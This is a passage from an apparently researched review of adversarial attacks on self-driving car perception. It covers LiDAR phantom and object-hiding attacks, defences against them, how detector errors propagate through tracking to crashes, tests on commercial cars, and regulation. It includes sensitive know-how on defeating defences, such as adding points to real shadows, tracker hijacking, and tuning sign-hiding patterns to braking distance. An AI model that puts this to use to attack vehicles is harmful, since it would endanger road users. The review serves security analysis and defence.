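Shadow-Catcher looks for points in this area, up to 20 centimetres above the ground. Real shadows can contain stray points, so Shadow-Catcher gives more weight to points near the object or along the middle of the shadow, and rejects the shadow if the overall score is too high. The tests added phantom cars, pedestrians and cyclists of up to 200 points to KITTI scans, 5 to 8 metres ahead. Shadow-Catcher caught 94% of the phantoms and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects.

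An attacker who knows about the check could add points to a real object's shadow, so that the software rejects the object. Hau and colleagues anticipated this and trained a second classifier to tell a phantom's shadow from a real shadow with added points. They calculated that even an attacker who knew everything about this classifier would need to add at least 200 points to fool it. But the calculation assumes that the shadow starts out empty, and about 14% of real shadows already contain clusters of points. Fewer added points might be enough in those shadows.

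The attacker could also give the phantom a realistic shadow. Each false point replaces the real one behind it, so a phantom as dense as a real object leaves the same gap behind it as the object would. An attacker with 200 points can do this beyond about 10 metres, which Hau and colleagues give as the limit of the defence. They write that no defence would be viable against an attacker who can match the LiDAR's point density.

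Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exorcising "Wraith"* that fixed rules can't handle complex traffic. They trained a network to judge whether a detected object is real, using its distance and the density of its points, and tested the defence in simulated drives with Apollo.

All these checks examine objects that the detector has reported, so they can't recover one that it has missed. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) instead proposes searching for shadows to find the objects that cast them. This can reveal a hidden object, but it takes an average of 36.5 seconds per scene, according to *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

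### Did the object come from somewhere?

Real objects don't appear from nowhere, so software can also detect phantom ones by comparing each scan with earlier ones. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) does this with the detector's bounding boxes. When Cho and colleagues tested that method with PointPillars, it caught 98.6% of dense phantom cars but only 56.9% of phantom pedestrians. It also flagged a fifth of clean scans.

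ADoPT, Cho and colleagues' own method, works on the points themselves. It estimates how each point has moved over the last ten scans, which cover one second. A penalty keeps neighbouring points moving together, because otherwise false points in the new scan can pull the estimates towards themselves. ADoPT then predicts where all the old points should be now, adds these predicted points to the new scan, and groups nearby points into clusters. It treats any cluster without predicted points as a phantom, because nothing in the earlier scans accounts for it.

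On nuScenes, ADoPT caught 95% to 98% of phantoms made of up to 200 points, with false alarms in 4.5% of clean scans. It caught 85.4% of sparser phantoms, with 9.3% false alarms. However, Cho and colleagues chose different clustering settings for the two attacks, and nobody would know in advance which attack a car would face. At ten scans a second, a 4.5% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm about every two seconds. The analysis takes 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 metres. A faster version takes 0.7 seconds but keeps only about 87% of the detection accuracy.

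Cho and colleagues tested ADoPT on phantoms that appear in a single scan, and they report no adaptive attack. An attacker could keep the phantom in place across scans. If ADoPT misses it at first, its points enter the history and make later scans look consistent. They suggest deleting suspicious points before they enter the history, but did not test this.

ADoPT also misses phantoms that touch a real object, because their points join the object's cluster. Cho and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway, but a phantom attached to a parked car could extend into the lane.

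### Finding the object that hides a car

Checks for phantoms don't help against an object on a car's roof, because the object is real and produces real echoes. The usual defence is to train the detector on similar objects. Zhang and colleagues object that the defender rarely knows which attack to expect, and write that such training has been ineffective. The claim that it has been ineffective is too strong, since Tu and colleagues' retrained detector missed only 14% of cars when they attacked it again.

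Zhang and colleagues' defence tries to remove the attacker's object from the scan. It first picks out a suspicious cluster of points ahead of the car. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) then searches the cluster for points that come from the object. The defence deletes these points before the detector runs, so that it can detect the hidden car. The defence doesn't need information about the number, shape or position of the attacker's objects.

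The team reports a high detection rate in simulation and with a real LiDAR. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector and can use any existing object attack. An attacker who also knew the search program could optimise an object to fool both, for example by making its points hard to separate from the car's. The same group published a follow-up on the defence's speed, *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2025).

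Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* that existing defences often target specific attacks and neglect attackers who adapt. In their system, one network generates a group of new detectors, so the attacker has no fixed model to study.

### Comparing sensors and comparing cars

Another option is to check one sensor against another. Khan and colleagues call the lack of such defences a major research gap. Without this check, two sensors may not help much, and retraining left most of the attacks working in 2021 tests by both Cao and colleagues and Park and colleagues. Comparing the LiDAR data with the camera image could expose a phantom on an empty road, but the frustum attack puts the phantom where the camera already shows a real car.

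In collaborative perception, vehicles share sensor data or detections by radio, which lets them compare results and detect objects hidden behind obstacles. A hacked vehicle could send false data, so the usual defences give less weight to any vehicle whose data conflicts with the rest, or exclude it.

*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustFlip, an attack that turns these defences against honest vehicles. It uses a physical object that the target car misses from behind but other cars detect from the side. The target accurately reports what it detects, but the defence marks it as untrustworthy. The attacker doesn't need to hack a vehicle or send a false message.

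The team tested four defences on simulated traffic. The table gives the strongest result for each defence among three types of object.

| Defence | Target penalised, no attack | Attack success | Attack success with TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| LUCIA | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |
| CAD | Not reported | 50.8% | 0.5% |

For CAD, success means only that the defence reported a conflict at the object's position. On recordings from real vehicles, MATE penalised the target in 55% of cases under attack, but also in 28% of cases without an attack.

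Liu and colleagues report that the attack lowered average precision by up to 6.0 percentage points. The largest drop came in a test with LUCIA in which the attack only slightly increased how often the defence penalised the target, from 31.7% to 32.9%. Some of the lost precision may therefore come from the object being hard to detect rather than from lost trust.

A fifth defence, ROBOSAC, mostly resisted the attack because it compares whole scenes, in which one disputed object makes little difference. For the same reason, it could miss a single false object from a hacked vehicle. Liu and colleagues found this trade-off across the defences, and the more sensitive ones were generally easier to turn against an honest car.

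Liu and colleagues' countermeasure, TrustReflect, makes each car run the defence's check on its own data and mark doubtful areas as uncertain. Other cars then ignore those areas when they calculate trust. A hacked car could use this to withhold data about an obstacle without losing trust, and Liu and colleagues leave that problem open.

In the only physical test, the team scanned full-size, unoptimised versions of two of the objects with a stationary LiDAR. A detector missed them from behind but found them from the side. The team did not test the attack on real cars that were sharing data.

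The next table compares the main defences. None of them counters a laser that erases a real object's points. The removal attack in *You Can't See Me* succeeded against two popular defences. Protection against such attacks still depends mainly on the sensor's pulse timing and fingerprinting.

| Defence | Attack covered | Measured effect | Cost in normal use | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw and adversarial training | Shifted points | PointNet's accuracy under attack rises from 0.3% to 52.1% | 0.5 points of accuracy | Yes, white-box |
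| Ji and colleagues' combination | Added, deleted or shifted points | Average accuracy under attack rises from 67% to 83% | 1.6 points of accuracy | No |
| CARLO | Phantom cars, up to 200 points | Attack success falls from 80% to 5.5% | None on KITTI, but flags 47% of clean nuScenes scans | Yes, mild; the frustum attack later beat it |
| SVF | Phantom cars, up to 200 points | Attack success falls from 80% to 2.3% | 2 to 3 points of precision | Yes, mild |
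| Shadow-Catcher | Phantoms within 10 metres | Catches 94% | Flags 6.9% of real objects | Yes, for points added to real shadows |
| ADoPT | Phantoms in a single scan | Catches 85% to 98% | Flags 4.5% to 9.3% of clean scans; 2.1-second delay | No |
| TrustReflect | Objects that make an honest car look dishonest | Attack success falls by 35% to 100% | Precision changes by −0.3 to +2.8 points | No |

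## Does a fooled detector mean a crash?

Most of the success rates in earlier sections describe a detector's output for a single scan or image, but a car doesn't brake on that output alone. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how a sensor error spreads through the rest of the software. They argue that an attack is dangerous only if its error persists through fusion and every later step and changes how the vehicle moves.

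### From a missed box to the brakes

After detection, a tracker links boxes that belong to the same object from frame to frame and estimates the object's position and speed. A prediction module then forecasts where each tracked object will go, a planner chooses a path and speed that avoid those predicted positions, and a controller operates the steering and brakes.

Detectors make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so a tracker has two thresholds. It starts a track only after the detector has reported an object in several frames in a row, which filters out brief phantoms. It deletes a track only after several misses in a row, which keeps real objects through brief gaps in detection. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) list Apollo's thresholds as 4 detections and 6 misses, and Autoware.AI's as 3 and 5. They also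 tested a research tracker that deletes a track only after 40 misses.

If a real obstacle has no track, the planner treats the space as free and the car may drive into it, as happened in simulation with Cao and colleagues' adversarial cone. A tracked phantom makes the planner brake unnecessarily, and the danger is a rear-end collision. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second and can brake equally hard, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs a gap of at least 22.5 metres to avoid a collision.

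Yahia and colleagues simulated this kind of crash. They had one vehicle follow a self-driving car and added false points, of the kind mirrors can produce, to the car's scans. Whenever the false points formed a prominent object, the car made an emergency stop and the vehicle behind hit it. The outcome depends on how closely that vehicle was following, so the simulation shows that such a crash can happen but not how often it would.

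A phantom also has to affect the planner's decisions. Zhang, Luo and colleagues write that it is still difficult to create one within 5 metres of a modern LiDAR. They consider it more feasible to create a moving phantom farther away. The prediction module extends the phantom's path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. The phantom must move consistently over many frames. They infer from published spoofing results that this is achievable, but did not test the whole sequence.

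### Why success per frame is not a crash rate

Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 16 \text{ metres}$$

If the car would normally detect an obstacle at 40 metres, a hiding attack has to last for the next 24 metres. The car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, which is 16 frames at 10 frames per second. If the attack hides the obstacle in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance that it works in all 16 is

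$$0.9^{16} \approx 18.5\%$$

Frames are not independent, though. Consecutive scans show almost the same view, so an attack that works in one will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, where the attack works either in every frame of an approach to the obstacle or in none, the chance that it works in every frame is 90%.

Success also changes with distance, which can instead lower the chance of hiding the obstacle in every frame. Suppose the attack always works in the first 12 frames but only 60% of the time in the last four, where the obstacle is closer. The average is still 90%, but if the frames are independent, the chance of hiding the obstacle in all 16 falls to 13%. If a study reports only an average over all frames, readers can therefore infer little about whether the car would stop.

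Tracking changes the result even more. The table keeps the 90% rate and the assumption of independent frames.

| Tracker | What the attack must achieve within 16 frames | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | A miss in every frame | 18.5% |
| No track yet, 4 detections in a row start one | No run of 4 detections | 99.9% |
| Track exists, 6 misses in a row delete it | A run of 6 misses | 93% |
| Track exists, 20 misses in a row delete it | A run of 20 misses | 0% |

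With Apollo's thresholds (the middle rows), tracking makes hiding an obstacle much easier than in the simple calculation, because the car ignores an isolated detection. The 93% is a high estimate of the attacker's success, since a car that has already tracked the obstacle may slow down before the track disappears. With the longer memory in the last row, the car reaches its braking point before the tracker drops the obstacle.

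Twenty frames at this rate is two seconds. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses the same duration, based on earlier recommendations, for how long a tracker keeps an object after the detector stops finding it. For a camera at 30 frames per second, that means 60 misses in a row. If frames were independent, even an attack that works in 98% of them would complete a given run of 60 only 30% of the time.

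### Misleading the tracker

Jia and colleagues therefore attacked the tracker's estimate of motion instead of trying to hide the object for two seconds. Their attack, tracker hijacking, erases an object's box in a camera image and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and estimates that the object is moving sideways.

The attacked tracker uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts an object's next position from its estimated velocity and then corrects both with the new detection. The correction normally smooths out errors, but a well-placed false box corrupts the velocity estimate. For example, suppose the false box adds a sideways error of 2 metres per second to a car's estimated velocity. A second later, the track is 2 metres from where it should be. When the true box returns, it may be too far from the track for the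 tracker to match them.

The false box has to be as far as possible from the track while still matching it. The attack looks for the shift $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ M(b+\delta,\ \tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M \le \lambda, \quad \mathrm{IoU}(b+\delta,\ \text{patch}) \ge \gamma$$

Here $b$ is the object's true box, $\tau$ is its track, and $M$ measures how badly the two match. The tracker rejects any match worse than $\lambda$. The last condition requires the false box to overlap the attacker's patch, because a patch affects detections near it most.

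On 20 driving videos, the attack needed two or three frames on average. With three attacked frames in a row, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time.

If hijacking moves a parked car's track into the lane, the false track can last for two seconds, long enough to cause an emergency stop. If it moves the track of a car ahead out of the lane, the detector finds the real car again at once, and the tracker starts a new track in only 0.2 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the self-driving car travels 3 metres in that time. This is much less dangerous than the false track in the lane, unless the two cars are already close or the attack continues.

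Jia and colleagues tested this on recorded video with a camera-only system, so the car never reacted to the false track. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied similar shifts in a simulation where the car did react. The simulated cars shared sensor data by radio, and the attacker falsified that data instead of deceiving a sensor. When the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane, it delayed the decision to brake in 4 of 10 cases. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5, and to 0.1 seconds in the worst case. The paper's own defence detected the attack in all 22 runs across both kinds of shift that the study tested.

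Other errors can grow after detection. Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second in a recorded nuScenes scene. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's track, which left the prediction module with too little history to forecast the car's path. In another test, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and BEVFusion missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. These are single demonstrations with altered data, so they show possible routes to a crash but not how often an attacker could use them.

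### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how much fooling a detector changes what a car does. They tested three published attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs, on four camera detectors in five attack-detector combinations. They printed the signs at full size and filmed them along a driver's path, from 45 metres away to 4 metres. This gave them a detection rate for each stretch of road.

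They then ran a simulated car at 40, 48 and 56 km/h and randomly dropped its stop-sign detections at the measured rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controls. The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of cases, averaged over the distances, but the car stopped at the line in every run.

The reason was the distance at which the attacks worked. At 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. One attack on YOLOv3 hid the sign well at long range, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it in 90% of frames, so the tracker kept tracking it.

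The highest rate, 71%, is also misleading. It belongs to an attack on YOLOv2, which could not detect even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres. The miss rate for the ordinary sign, averaged in the same way, is 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. This makes its failure to affect the car much less surprising.

The team then redesigned the attacks around the car's braking. They ignored distances at which the car could no longer stop and distances at which the detector could not yet find the sign. They also changed how often each apparent size of the sign appeared during optimisation. Because apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, the share of frames that show the sign at size $s$ when the car drives at constant speed is

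$$p(s) \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

The sign's apparent size doubles as the car goes from 40 metres away to 20, and doubles again from 20 to 10. The first doubling takes twice as long at constant speed, so it spans twice as many frames. Earlier attacks gave every size equal weight.

| Detector | Sign missed, averaged over distance | Ran the sign at 40 km/h | At 48 km/h | At 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
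| YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 0% → 100% | Left out | Left out |
| YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | Left out |
| YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

(Each entry gives the original attack and then the redesigned one. The team left out speeds at which the car also failed to stop for an ordinary sign, and the 10% needed an extra adjustment to the pattern.)

A modest rise in the detector's error rate could therefore turn a harmless attack into one that worked every time. The redesigned pattern hid the sign from YOLOv5 in over 93% of frames between 20 and 35 metres, but in less than 5% between 5 and 15 metres. By the time the detector found the sign again, a car travelling at 56 km/h was too close to stop in time.

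The success of the original attack on YOLOv5 also depended on how hard the car braked and which tracking thresholds it used. At 56 km/h, the attack never worked if the car braked at 6 metres per second squared. If the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, the attack made it run the sign 20% of the time with Apollo's thresholds and 50% with Autoware.AI's. The redesigned attack succeeded in at least 90% of runs with every combination.

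Hiding pedestrians was easier than hiding stop signs. A T-shirt pattern published in 2020 already led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs across three detectors and the same speeds, and the redesign raised this to 82%. The team reports no collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of these crashes may be due to weak detectors rather than the pattern. Still, the claim that earlier attacks had no effect on driving holds only for the stop signs.

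These results cover only cameras, and the attacker knew each model's internals. The simulation also dropped detections independently of one another, an assumption that the 16-frame calculation gives reason to doubt. If real misses come in longer runs, the tracker would lose the sign more often than in these tests.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

Commercial cars are a harder test because their software is secret. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published hiding attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They used public detectors to make the patterns and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars.

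Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But the attacks that worked had a 100% success rate against particular functions of particular cars, including one for which the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%. Transfer rates between research models were therefore a poor guide to success against commercial cars, sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

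Part of the explanation seems to be memory. Once these cars had detected a sign, they remembered its type and position until they passed it, however long that took. A hiding attack must then succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a phantom attack needs to succeed only once. If $p_i$ is the chance of success at moment $i$ and the moments are independent, the two chances are

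$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_i p_i, \qquad P_{\text{phantom}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

If each moment is independent, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time has an 18.5% chance of working at all 16 moments in a row, while a phantom attack that works only 10% of the time has an 81.5% chance of working at least once. When Wang, Xie and colleagues took memory into account, some attacks that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

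This memory works for signs because they stay in one place. A car can't remember a pedestrian's position in the same way, because the pedestrian may have moved. The result also covers only driver-assistance systems that read signs with a camera, so it doesn't give a success rate for attacks on LiDAR or robotaxis.

### How much of the evidence covers a whole car?

Two reviews counted how often researchers test attacks under the conditions that matter here. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation that Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined, researchers had tested only four against a system that fuses sensors. Khan and colleagues also found few attacks on fusion, and cite only four of their 48 studies as manipulating several sensors together. Fifteen of the 48 included a real-world test, and fewer covered different kinds of weather. Real-world tests include those on parked cars and printed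 signs, so tests on moving self-driving cars are rarer still.

Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to cost. A road test needs a closed track, an instrumented car and a safety driver, and common simulators don't model spoofing or other physical attacks well.

There are good reasons to doubt that the published rates would carry over to a commercial robotaxi. It has more sensors than most of the systems researchers attack and can compare what it detects with a detailed map. Its software may also contain simple safeguards that a research model lacks. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's path before predicting its motion, and may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that this would undermine a published attack meant to make a parked car seem about to pull out. Apollo also uses its neural prediction model only when an object is close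 and the road has no clear lane markings, so an attack on that model would often have no effect.

But none of these safeguards shows that a commercial car is secure. Wang, Luo and colleagues turned failed attacks into successful ones by designing them for the whole car, and an attacker could do the same after buying or renting a commercial model. Maps can help when the detector misses a stop sign, but not when it misses a pedestrian. Extra sensors help only if the software uses them well, and several detectors that combine sensors have failed when an attacker manipulated just one. Secrecy makes attacks harder, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking a company's defences. In Sato and colleagues' tests on a moving car, some spoofing attacks on the sensor worked at normal speeds, though a human was driving.

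Zhang, Luo and colleagues' graphs show where an attack might fail, but not how probable each failure is. For instance, an attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames is rated "medium" at most for continuity. Fifteen specialists each checked the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. Most judged it accurate, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty, the part a crash rate would depend on most.

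### Driverless cars in service

The number of people who depend on these systems has grown quickly. Waymo gives more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles (about 437 million kilometres) without a driver. The company calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

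A low crash rate in normal driving doesn't show how a car would cope with an attack, because an attacker deliberately creates the rare conditions in which a detector fails. Ordinary failures don't measure a car's vulnerability to attack either. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones, but those incidents weren't attacks and don't show how easily someone could spoof the cars' LiDARs.

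Crash totals don't measure how often attacks happen. The 617 automated-vehicle crashes that Khan and colleagues cite, reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, include crashes of every kind. An investigator who had only the final list of detections might mistake a successful hiding attack for an ordinary miss. The raw LiDAR data would be more useful, since a removal attack can leave scattered points or an unexplained gap where the object should have been. An adversarial object would be harder to recognise, because every sensor would have worked normally.

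### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing cybersecurity before they can get approval for a new type of vehicle. They must assess and reduce the risks to that vehicle and monitor new attacks. The regulation lists manipulating the information a sensor collects as a threat, but the example it gives is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The United States doesn't belong to the agreement behind the regulation, so the regulation doesn't apply to Waymo's service there.

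The 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers should carry out such a risk assessment. They identify what an attacker could damage, estimate how feasible and how harmful each attack would be, and decide how to deal with the risk. The standard doesn't prescribe particular technology, so manufacturers choose among pulse fingerprinting, cross-checks and other defences.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It calls for developers to show that errors in a model's output don't create an unreasonable risk, and it mainly addresses failures in normal use rather than attacks. None of the three documents sets a minimum rate at which a car must detect pedestrians while someone is interfering with its sensors.
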